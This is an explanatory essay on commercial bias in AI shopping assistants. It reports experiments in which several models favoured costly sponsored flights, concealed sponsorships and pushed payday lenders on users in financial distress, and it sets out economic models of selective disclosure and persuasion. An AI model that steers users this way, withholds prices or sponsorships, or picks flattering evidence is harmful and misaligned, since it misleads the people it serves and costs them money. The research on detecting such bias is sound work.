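In the main experiment, a model acted as a booking assistant for a travel company that earned extra commission from a few airlines. Its standing instructions encouraged it to favour those airlines but did not require it to. When a user asked for help choosing a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random each time so that bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They also varied whether details in the request suggested a privileged or a disadvantaged user, and whether the model reasoned before answering. They ran 100 trials for each combination.

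Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The models differed a great deal, and a model that did well on one test could do badly on another:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Raised a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Recommended a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | at least 60% |
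| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The disclosure figures come from a second experiment, in which the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked to book with it. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, including GPT-5.1 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast every time. The percentages in the table cover only the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. Across all models, 65% of these replies did not disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price to avoid an unfavourable comparison. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but Grok described the sponsored flight more favourably than the user's choice about 95% of the time.

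In the payday lender test, the user was in serious financial trouble, and the model had instructions to promote certain lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". These lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, but the other models tested did so at least 60% of the time. In a milder test, every model solved the user's maths problem, but some also promoted a paid study service the user no longer needed. Grok did this in 47% of its replies, Claude in 25% and GPT-5.1 in none.

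### Apparent wealth and the size of the commission

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed privileged and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of privileged users. For disadvantaged users, Wu and colleagues give Gemini's rate as 27% in one place and 0% in another, but only 0% fits its overall average of 37%. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike. But in different tests by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, the later Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy profiles than to low-income ones, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026).

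To separate concern for the user from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the company would earn, from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₙ is the price of the ordinary flight, cₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability. α is the model's general tendency to favour sponsors. β is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission, like μ in the jacket example. An extra $600 is 60% of the wealth of someone with $1,000 but only 0.3% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β will recommend the expensive flight more readily to the richer person.

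Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This suggests that they mostly followed a general request to favour sponsors rather than working out what would earn the company the most. Even when the user could afford only the cheap ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

### How much the experiments show

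Wu and colleagues asked the models to favour sponsors, so the experiments measure how readily a model follows an operator's instructions at the user's expense. They don't show that any company gives its assistant such instructions. Nor are they evidence that ads influence ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI places those ads outside the answer and says the two are independent.

Complying with an operator isn't always wrong, either. A customer on an airline's own website expects to hear about that airline's flights. Complying is worse when the user believes the assistant is comparing flights for them, and worse still when the assistant doesn't mention the sponsorship. The payday lender result is the hardest to excuse as obedience, because the instructions asked for a promotion only if it was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude's refusals show that a model can follow that condition.

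Telling a model to be loyal to the customer doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the expensive flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A travel agency that wrote this instruction in good faith would have had to test the assistant to find out that the instruction had backfired.

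*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. A short request for a neutral comparison table removed nearly all of these recommendations. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

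The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. In Maier and colleagues' new trials, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71%, by their calculation, in the original study. They think OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Their first attempt produced a rate of only 4.7% because they hadn't allowed long enough replies from the AI model that judged the answers. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

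### Advertisements aimed at software agents

Some ads now reach an AI agent before they reach a person. Agents often get information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside services. An agent looking for a jacket might query a shopping service's MCP server and receive a list of products, some of which earn the service money.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 open MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. That count includes servers with ordinary commission links, and it is a minimum because the researchers couldn't check servers that require a login. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many servers changed their ads when the researchers expressed an intention to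 buy, but none of them changed how much they disclosed.

This kind of advertising is rare so far, but it makes an ad shown beside the answer harder to distinguish from an incentive that shapes the answer. The ad becomes part of the material the model uses to write its recommendation, and the user sees a label only if the model passes it on. A developer that has refused to sell ads could therefore still deliver advice that a third party has paid to influence. Server operators also have a reason to leave the label out, since AI agents tend to avoid products marked as sponsored.

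### The case for advertising

The main argument for advertising is that it funds the service for people who can't or won't pay. Large AI systems are expensive to run, and a company that relied on subscriptions alone might offer free users a much worse service or none. Many users seem willing to accept ads in return for free access. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that 83% of 409 people who use AI systems to find answers would continue to use free versions with ads.

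Critics reply that this gives people with less money a worse adviser. Wu and colleagues expect products with ads to serve users considerably less well than ad-free versions, and the finding that accounts from poorer neighbourhoods see more ads adds to the concern. But if ads don't influence the answers, a free user gets the same recommendation as a subscriber on the same model, plus a separate ad they can ignore. The objection is much stronger when incentives shape the answer itself, because free users would then make worse purchases.

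OpenAI also argues that ads help people find options they would otherwise have missed. This has some force because AI models leave out many established brands when they recommend from memory, and an ad can show a user one of them. Small companies can advertise too. In May 2026, OpenAI dropped a $200,000 minimum for advertisers, according to the Star-Telegram. But an auction favors companies that are willing to pay for attention, which aren't necessarily the ones the user would most like to discover. A search that deliberately included lesser-known brands could provide the same benefit without payment.

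### The case against advertising

People may trust an assistant as they would an adviser with no stake in the sale. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labelling ads doesn't help much, because users can't check whether the company has also adjusted the answer in an advertiser's favour. The best reply is that users can't check an assistant without ads for hidden bias either, and a labelled ad at least reveals one of the company's interests. Outside researchers can also look for bias that individual users can't see. These points make it look arbitrary to distrust only assistants with ads, but advertising still gives a company an extra motive to change its answers.

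In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer argues that advertisers become a second group of customers with more money than the users, so the company gradually starts to serve them instead. This could happen without anyone deciding to sell recommendations. If a company keeps testing small changes and adopting those that raise revenue, some of them might make the answers more favourable to advertisers.

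Early results suggest that the pressure is real. Shops earned $0.89 from each visit through a ChatGPT ad and $2.45 from each visit through a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). To match Google's rate of return, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26, but one known advertiser paid $1.72. If these figures are typical, OpenAI will eventually have to lower its prices or make its ads more effective, which it could do by moving them closer to the recommendation.

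OpenAI responds that its business depends on trust. It argues that an assistant that gave bad advice for money would lose users to competitors, including ones without ads, and says its measures of trust have stayed strong as advertising has expanded. The risk of losing users is a good reason to expect OpenAI to avoid obvious corruption, but it offers less protection against a slight change in ranking, because users can't respond to a change they don't notice.

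The new formats will make the promise of independence harder to keep. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT users. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). If a sponsored agent answers a shopper's questions directly, the ad and the answer are the same text, so they can no longer be separated by putting the ad in its own box.

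## What a shopper can conclude from evidence someone else selected

A reply can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, as when models in Wu and colleagues' experiments promoted a sponsored flight without giving its price. How badly it misleads depends on how the reader assumes its contents were chosen.

### Three positive reviews

Suppose a pair of headphones is equally likely to be good or bad. Each reviewer independently writes a positive review with probability 0.8 if the headphones are good and 0.4 if they are bad. A shopper asks an assistant about the headphones and sees three positive reviews.

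If the assistant picked those reviews at random, each one is twice as likely to come from a good pair as from a bad pair. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that the headphones are good double with each review, rising from 1:1 to 8:1. The probability is then 8/9, or about 0.89.

Now suppose the assistant holds ten reviews and shows three positive ones whenever it has that many. The shopper sees the same screen but learns only that at least three of the ten reviews were positive. Good headphones almost always pass that test, and bad ones pass it 83% of the time:

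P(good | three positive reviews shown) = 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.8327) ≈ 0.55

Whether the reviews were picked or randomly sampled can change the decision. Suppose good headphones are worth $40 more to the shopper than they cost, and bad ones $60 less. If the reviews are a random sample, the headphones have a 0.89 probability of being good, and buying them brings an expected gain of about $29. If the reviews were picked, the probability is 0.55, and buying brings an expected loss of about $5. A shopper who mistakes picked reviews for a random sample will buy the headphones despite the expected loss.

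The three reviews become less informative as the assistant has more to choose from:

| Reviews the assistant holds | Probability that the headphones are good |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.50 |

When an AI system has 20 reviews to pick from, the shopper learns almost nothing from the ones it shows. In the API tests by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT retrieved far more pages than it cited. It could therefore have picked the flattering ones, though the gap doesn't show that it did.

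### Why silence should give a seller away

A shopper who knows how evidence was selected can correct for the selection. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows how far that correction could go, using the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and can't lie about it, but may leave the label vague or blank. Buyers know these conditions and can count the apples for free after the sale.

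If a label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, they should conclude that the box is empty. Once buyers reason this way, sellers gain nothing by being vague, so their best policy is to print the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with 100 apples disclose, so a blank label can hide at most 99. Sellers with 99 then disclose too, and so on down. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

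Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. Since a rational buyer's opinion is never too low and isn't too high on average, it must match the full data every time. The buyer's "extreme skepticism" compels the salesman to disclose, because the buyer assumes he withholds information only if it is very unfavourable.

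If the shopper knew that the assistant had ten reviews of the headphones and would show every positive one, three positive reviews would mean that the other seven were negative. The probability that the headphones are good would then be about 0.004.

The figure of 0.55 applies when there is room for only three reviews. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. He finds an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, in which the salesman reports the most favourable pieces that fit. The buyer expects this and assumes that nothing hidden is better than the worst item shown. This version is closer to an AI answer, which has room for only a few items, but the buyer still needs to know how many pieces of data the salesman has.

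Unravelling also requires claims that someone can check. Grossman points out that a doctor can state which medical school they attended, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. An assistant's claim that a phone is "the best" is also too vague. Where quality is hard to verify, Grossman argues that a warranty can substitute for disclosure, because buyers will suspect a seller who won't cover breakdowns. A developer could in principle back its assistant's recommendations similarly, for example by paying for returns.

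Sellers may stay silent even when disclosure is free and checkable. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that this can happen when products have several attributes and buyers want different things. Under some combinations of preferences, firms with good products and those with bad ones both have reason to say nothing, so a shopper can no longer infer from silence that a product is bad. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, consider buyers who don't realise that a particular drawback could exist. The more of these buyers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose it. For example, a shopper who has never heard of plucking feathers from live birds won't notice that a down jacket's description omits it.

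### Rival informants

Hearing from several interested parties can make up for a buyer's lack of scepticism, but not always. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition among them may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what each party wants. If the decision-maker is less capable or less informed, competition isn't generally enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In some other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and a good deal of scepticism.

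Gentzkow and Kamenica, writing about competition between persuaders, draw a useful test from the same work: whatever the truth is, some informant must want it known. The maker of a synthetic jacket has a reason to bring up how down is produced, and the maker of a down jacket has a reason to publish a warmth rating. A fairly naive shopper who hears from both can learn a lot. But neither company gains by telling shoppers that the coat they already own is good enough.

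Asking a second AI assistant helps less than hearing from a rival manufacturer. The second answer may well contain new facts, since ChatGPT and Gemini mostly show different websites. But the two developers' interests aren't opposed as the jacket makers' are. If both developers earned money when people bought things, neither would have a commercial reason to recommend keeping the old coat.

### Advice that nobody can check

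Much of what an assistant writes is opinion. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can verify. In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) explains that the sender can choose any message whatever the facts are, unlike in verifiable disclosure, where the facts limit what the sender can say.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) finds that a biased sender whose claims can't be checked reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. To see why, suppose a jacket's warmth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The shopper wants an accurate estimate and knows the salesperson is biased. The salesperson does best if the shopper's estimate is one point too high, since a larger exaggeration would lead to returns, and loses more the further the estimate is from that target.

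The salesperson can't credibly state an exact score. If the shopper believed "5", the salesperson would say "5" when the truth was 4. If the shopper subtracted a point, the salesperson would add another. But two vaguer words can be credible. If "cool" means a score below 3 and "warm" means a score above it, the shopper estimates 1.5 for a cool jacket and 6.5 for a warm one, the middle of each range. When the true score is exactly 3, the salesperson would like an estimate of 4, which is 2.5 points from both. Below 3, "cool" serves the salesperson better, and above 3, "warm" does, so the salesperson has no reason to misuse either word.

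With two words, the dividing line falls at

cutoff = 5 − 2 × bias

so a bias of 2.5 points or more pushes it to zero, and the shopper learns nothing. A bias of half a point would leave room for three levels of warmth. Sobel and Crawford prove the general version under further assumptions: if both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

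Chakraborty and Harbaugh write that cheap talk about a single quality works only if the incentive to exaggerate isn't too large. A seller who just wants shoppers to think as highly as possible of a jacket therefore can't convey anything by praising it. Comparisons may still be credible. A salesperson who earns the same commission on every jacket has a reason to oversell jackets in general but little reason to lie about which one is warmest. For a shopper who has already decided to buy a jacket, a seller's interest in selling one jacket over another is the more serious bias.

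Shoppers often don't know whether an adviser is biased. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe a version of Morgan and Stocken's model that allows for this uncertainty. In some of its equilibria, advisers whose interests match those of the person they advise can convey sufficiently bad news precisely. Intuitively, an adviser who earns money from a sale has little reason to criticize the product, so a warning is easier to believe than praise.

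Removing the commission doesn't guarantee frank advice. Chung and Harbaugh find that even experts known to be unbiased pander by recommending what the decision-maker already favours. An adviser may recommend the wool jacket only because the shopper mentioned liking it before asking for advice.

### Choosing what to find out

A sender can also influence a decision by designing the investigation and then reporting its result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses, but must by law report the outcome in full.

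With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30%. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that gives:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 |
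| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts. She convicts 60 people, twice as many as are guilty, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her verdicts are correct in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

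The shopping equivalent is an assistant whose operator earns money from each sale. Suppose 30 of 100 jackets would suit a shopper, who will buy any jacket that is at least 50% likely to suit. The operator could have the assistant recommend all 30 suitable jackets and 30 of the others. The shopper would follow every recommendation, even knowing that half of the recommended jackets would not suit. When an assistant chooses which pages to search and which features to ask about, its choice resembles the prosecutor's choice of tests. Li's slanted questions about headphones took effect at this stage, before there was any evidence to hide.

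In the prosecutor's design, a result that points to innocence is always right. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that whenever the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she can be certain it is the correct one. This is another reason to take an adviser's "don't buy it" more seriously than an endorsement.

The prosecutor's success depends on committing to a method that the judge understands. A developer can commit to a method more easily than most salespeople, because the same model answers millions of people. But users don't see the method, and an update can change it quickly, so they are in a weaker position than the judge, who knows how likely an innocent person is to fail the test.

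### Where AI assistants differ from the models

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but someone using an assistant usually doesn't know how many reviews it found, whether it read them or whether it searched at all. If the assistant mentions no battery problems, the phone may have none, or the assistant may have left them out or never come across them. Assuming the worst about whatever is omitted isn't practical, because an answer that lists three phones omits hundreds, most of which have no serious problems.

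The shopper may not know why the assistant chose the evidence either. Suppose the shopper with three positive headphone reviews thinks it equally likely that the assistant picked them at random or picked them from ten to promote the product. The probability that the headphones are good is then about 0.63. This is lower than 0.72, the midpoint between 0.89 (random selection) and 0.55 (promotional selection), because an assistant that promotes products is much more likely to show three positive reviews, so seeing only praise is itself a reason to suspect promotion.

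Biases that nobody intended are harder still to correct for. A shopper can interpret a salesman's silence because the salesman wants to sell, but the shopping agents that favoured products in the top row of a page had no such motive, so asking who benefits would not have revealed the preference. The economic models are of little help in finding biases that come from training, and testing works better.

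A user who relies on a single assistant also has only one informant. A list of cited sources can look like several informants, but the same system chose them all. The three positive reviews came from independent people but were still weak evidence because one assistant picked them.

### Whether people discount what they aren't told

In laboratory experiments, people don't react to silence as strongly as the theory of unravelling requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback.

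How much the senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Senders benefited from withholding bad news because enough receivers were too trusting.

The finding about feedback is discouraging for shopping because someone who buys the down jacket learns whether it is warm but never finds out how the omitted synthetic one would have compared. Purchases such as phones and car seats also come years apart. A column about the experiments on the economics site VoxEU urges policymakers to help customers understand what a seller's silence means. The game was much simpler than a conversation with an AI assistant, so the results don't show how well users notice steering by an assistant. Researchers have tested that separately. But the results do undermine the argument that ordinary suspicion will force companies to disclose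 everything.

### Depending on experts

People can't avoid relying on evidence that others have selected. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes up the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that nobody has the time, ability or resources to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of people who know more. Hardwig held that this dependence can be rational, because someone who insisted on working everything out alone would often end up with worse beliefs.

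Hardwig later argued that trust in an expert is well placed only if the expert speaks truthfully and recognises the limits of their own expertise. A layperson can't check the expert's work in full, so trusting an expert is partly a judgement about character. Shoppers face a similar difficulty with an assistant, but its character is harder to judge. They can't infer much about its honesty from a friendly tone, because the developer can train it to sound friendly.

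The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust that doesn't require any view about character. Trusting something in this sense means relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A climber trusts a rope this way, and people can trust a search engine or an online calendar the same way. This saves mental effort that people can't spare, but it also leaves them exposed because they have stopped checking.

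Nguyen's account explains why advice to stay sceptical has limited value for shoppers. An assistant no longer saves shoppers much work if they have to question every omission. But the calculation with three reviews assumes a shopper who still asks where the reviews came from. One who has stopped asking will treat them as a random sample and arrive at 0.89. Not asking could be sensible if other people had tested the assistant, just as a climber can stop worrying about a rope that someone else has inspected.

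### A proposal for trustworthy AI agents

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describe what would justify such trust in "epistemic AI agents". These are AI systems that pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and influence what people know. The researchers propose that these agents should be demonstrably competent, make claims that others could prove wrong if they were false, and behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, for example by being truthful and admitting ignorance.

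A competent assistant distinguishes established facts, such as a jacket's price, from inferences, opinions and speculation, such as a guess about how long the jacket will last. It should also be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change the conclusion, so that others can challenge its claims. In the three-jacket example, the assistant could say that the synthetic jacket ranks second, but that the wool one would replace it if the user cared more than three times as much about warmth as about price. The user could then correct the assistant if it had guessed their priorities wrong.

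This would help with the review problem only if the explanation covered what the assistant left out. Marchal and colleagues define truthfulness as avoiding false statements, and an assistant that shows three real reviews out of ten meets that definition. But they also want an agent's record to include the criteria it used to vet evidence, and they suggest penalising agents that reach their goals by misleading people. A shopping assistant that followed the proposal might report that it had found ten reviews, three of them positive. That report would lower the shopper's estimate from 0.55 to 0.004.

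Marchal and colleagues acknowledge serious obstacles. A model's account of its own reasoning can be a plausible story produced after the answer was already determined. Long explanations are also tiring to read, and users may ignore them or trust the system more just because it offers one. The proposal therefore also relies on outside support, such as secure records of where information came from and who owns each agent. Human experts work within similar arrangements, including peer review and penalties for dishonesty. The proposal is a plan for research and policy, and it leaves open whether all of this can be built.

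It also raises the possibility of using one agent to check another. An agent working for the user could look for conflicts of interest in a salesperson's or broker's advice, giving a lone shopper a source of information whose interests oppose the seller's. But Marchal and colleagues warn that agents might create a false consensus by producing content that seems to come from several independent sources. A second agent is a useful check only if it has different evidence and no stake in the sale.

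### When relying on a curator is reasonable

Without an assistant, a shopper would usually do a hurried search, which has its own biases. A knowledgeable assistant with a slight bias can easily do better. Relying on it is reasonable if, even allowing for its bias, it is likely to lead to a better choice than what the shopper would actually do without it.

To make that allowance, the shopper needs a rough idea of how the assistant selects evidence and who gains from the selection. A known bias does limited damage, because a shopper who knows that the reviews are the best three of ten can settle on 0.55 and look for more evidence. If the bias is unknown, the shopper has more reason to trust prices and measurements, which are easy to check, and warnings, which usually work against a seller's interest. Praise for a single product deserves the least weight.

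Someone also has to be able to detect when the assistant goes wrong. Shoppers may reasonably leave this to independent researchers who test the system regularly, publish their findings and retest it after major updates. Without such testing, shoppers must rely mainly on the developer's word.

The argument for deferring to experts also applies only to what they know better than the person deferring. An assistant may know far more than the shopper about how headphones perform, so it makes sense to rely on it for that. But the shopper knows better how much comfort is worth to them, so it is less reasonable to let the assistant decide that without asking.

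Finally, how good the evidence must be depends on what the shopper could gain or lose. At a probability of 0.55, buying is worthwhile on average only if the possible loss is less than about 1.2 times the possible gain, so the headphones that could gain the shopper $40 or lose them $60 are a bad bet. But if free returns cut the loss to $10, buying has an expected gain of about $17, and the same three hand-picked reviews are reason enough to try them. A child's car seat needs much better evidence, because a parent may not find out that the seat is bad until a crash.

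## Whether curation replaces the user's values

Since shoppers know their own priorities best, the most serious charge against AI curation is value substitution, in which the developer's priorities settle the choice instead. As an argument, the charge has five premises:

1. The assistant's selection affects what the user buys.
2. Developer values influence the selection.
3. For some users, that influence leads to a different result from the one their own priorities would have produced.
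4. These users haven't agreed to the influence and can't easily discover or reverse it.
5. When another party's priorities settle a person's choice in this way, they replace that person's values.

If all five premises are true, AI curation replaces some users' values with the developer's. Evidence that most shortlists serve people well would not refute this conclusion, because it covers only some users.

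The experiments on page position, sales phrases and commissions already give Premise 2 good support. For the argument to work, only one kind of developer value has to influence the shortlist.

### Whether the selection affects purchases

In surveys, people who shop with AI describe themselves as careful. Product.ai found that 86% of them check the AI's recommendation against another source before they buy, according to Business Journal Daily. PSE Consulting found that 92% of consumers read customer reviews before buying a product an AI tool suggested, TechRound reports. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) cites research in which consumers rejected about six in ten of the products AI shopping assistants suggested.

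An assistant can have complete influence over what shoppers buy even if they reject most of its suggestions. Someone who gets a shortlist of three jackets and buys one has rejected 67% of the suggestions and still bought from the list. A better measure of independence would be how often people reject the whole shortlist and buy something that wasn't on it.

Checking has a similar limit. A shopper who reads reviews of the synthetic jacket may learn that its zip breaks, but won't learn from them that the assistant left out a cheaper, warmer jacket.

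ChannelX (2026) reports that the e-commerce company Rithum found 64% of people aged 18 to 27 buy on an AI recommendation without verifying it anywhere else. That is hard to reconcile with Product.ai's 86%, even allowing for age. Both companies have a commercial interest in AI shopping, and both figures are self-reported.

Records of behaviour are better evidence. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied people who had shown no recent interest in a brand. After an assistant recommended the brand, Google searches for its name rose by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its website by 2.4 points, compared with matched earlier periods. The researchers had to separate real recommendations from passing mentions such as "your Netflix download", because users who got such mentions were already customers and would have visited anyway.

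In their later study of individual products, Iannelli and Ai found that 9.3% of answers naming a specific product led to a search for that product's name, about 24 times the usual rate. So some of the independent checking that shoppers report probably starts with a name the assistant supplied. When the same people were equally active online but hadn't received such an answer, visits to the product didn't rise. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the shoppers were already going to visit the product.

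Shoppers may also underestimate how early the influence begins. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers and found that no more than 11% would let AI make a purchase decision, even for things like household supplies. They were more open to help with research and comparison. Shoppers who use AI this way still seem to make the final decision, but the AI can leave out a product, such as a down jacket, before they see the options.

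A modest form of Premise 1 is therefore true. Most answers don't lead to a store visit within a day, but the product an assistant names affects where some people go.

### Default, persistent weight and exclusion

Whether the developer's influence changes the result depends on how easily the user can override it. Suppose the developer objects to cruelty in farming and adds animal welfare to each jacket's score with a weight of 0.5. This could be a default, which the user replaces by saying how much animal welfare matters to them, or a persistent weight, which stays in the score whatever the user says. The developer could also exclude the down jacket before the ranking begins.

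The table lists the two jackets that each user would see, in order.

| The user's priorities | No developer influence | Default | Persistent weight | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and warmth equally; doesn't mention animals | Down, synthetic | Synthetic, down | Synthetic, down | Synthetic, wool |
| Price and warmth equally; says animals don't matter | Down, synthetic | Down, synthetic | Synthetic, down | Synthetic, wool |
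| Price 0.3, warmth 0.3, animal welfare 0.4 | Synthetic, down | Synthetic, down | Synthetic, wool | Synthetic, wool |

The user who gives animal welfare a weight of 0.4 should get the synthetic jacket, which scores 7.5 against 5.9 for down and 5.3 for wool. It ranks first for this user in every column, so we can't learn anything about the developer from their top recommendation. We can learn more from the user who says that animals don't matter, who should get the down jacket. They do get it with a default, but with the persistent weight the synthetic jacket still ranks first, by 11 to 9.5.

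A persistent weight can also distort the list for someone who shares the developer's concern. It counts animal welfare twice for the user who already gave it a weight of 0.4, which raises wool's score to 7.8 while down stays at 6.9. The list then no longer reflects the balance between price, warmth and welfare that this user asked for.

A persistent weight can also be too small to change a ranking. If the weight is below about 0.29, the down jacket still comes first for the user who cares only about price and warmth. The developer's values are part of the score, but they haven't replaced the user's values in this list. The same weight could still decide between two jackets with closer scores.

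The practical test of whether curation replaces the user's values is to keep the products the same, change the user's stated priorities and see whether the selection changes accordingly. In Allouah and colleagues' mock store, instructions could override the shopping agents' preference for products labeled "Overall Pick", as they would a default, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still favored products in certain positions on the page.

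### Whether the user could find out

A user can discover a default by objecting to it, but only if they suspect that animal welfare affected the ranking. An attentive user might suspect a persistent weight on seeing that the second jacket is both cheaper and warmer than the first, but nothing on the screen would show them that a product had been excluded.

Random variation makes it harder for users to tell whether an AI system has responded to their stated values. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT often recommends different products when someone repeats a question. A user who adds "I don't care about animal welfare" and gets a new list can't tell whether that sentence caused the change. They would have to ask the question several times with and without the sentence and compare the results, which an auditor can do but few shoppers will.

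*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy into competence, the ability to make good decisions, and authenticity, which requires a person's motives and values to be their own. Competence includes knowing when to rely on a tool and when to question it. A broken shovel looks and feels broken, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan. AI systems usually give no such warning, so people can't reliably tell whether their decisions are advancing their own values.

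Buijsman and colleagues focus mainly on skilled decisions in fields such as medicine and finance, but the point applies even more strongly to shopping, because a shopper rarely learns about a jacket they weren't shown, whereas a doctor may eventually learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

### No selection is neutral

There may be no neutral shortlist for the developer to tamper with, though the charge of replacement seems to assume one. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) argues that default rules, framing and starting points inevitably influence people's choices, so a form of paternalism is unavoidable. In the paper's example, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, a cafeteria director discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She has to put the food in some order, and she could choose one that makes customers better off, one at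 random, or one that makes them as obese as possible.

A shopping assistant that lists jackets has to put one of them first. If every possible list favours something, the developer's list may impose no more on the shopper than any other would.

But the cafeteria example also contains the answer to this objection, because nobody would defend the third arrangement on the ground that the food has to go somewhere. According to a critical essay in Cato Unbound, calling paternalism inevitable is itself a way of framing the issue, because it moves readers from whether to steer people to how. The developer must influence the user somehow, but it doesn't have to rank products contrary to the user's stated priorities.

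Unlike the cafeteria director, who arranges one counter for everybody, an assistant writes a separate list for each person and can ask what they want. Its list should therefore be compared with one that follows that user's priorities, which needn't be neutral. Even for the "no developer influence" column in the table, someone had to decide which criteria to score and how to turn a price into a number out of ten. A ranking based on those choices can still change when the user's priorities do.

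The objection is strongest for the user who says nothing about animals, because the assistant has to assume something. Some silent users care about animal welfare as much as the user who gave it 0.4, and others don't care at all. Putting synthetic first costs an indifferent user two points compared with down. Putting down first costs a concerned user 1.6 points. If a point is worth the same to everyone, synthetic should come first only if more than about 56% of silent users are concerned:

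1.6q > 2(1 − q), so q > 0.56

where q is the share of silent users who are concerned. A developer can therefore defend a default as an estimate of what its users want, and the estimate can turn out to be wrong. A developer that would keep synthetic first even if only 10% of users cared about animals may have good reasons, but it can't claim to be guessing the user's wishes.

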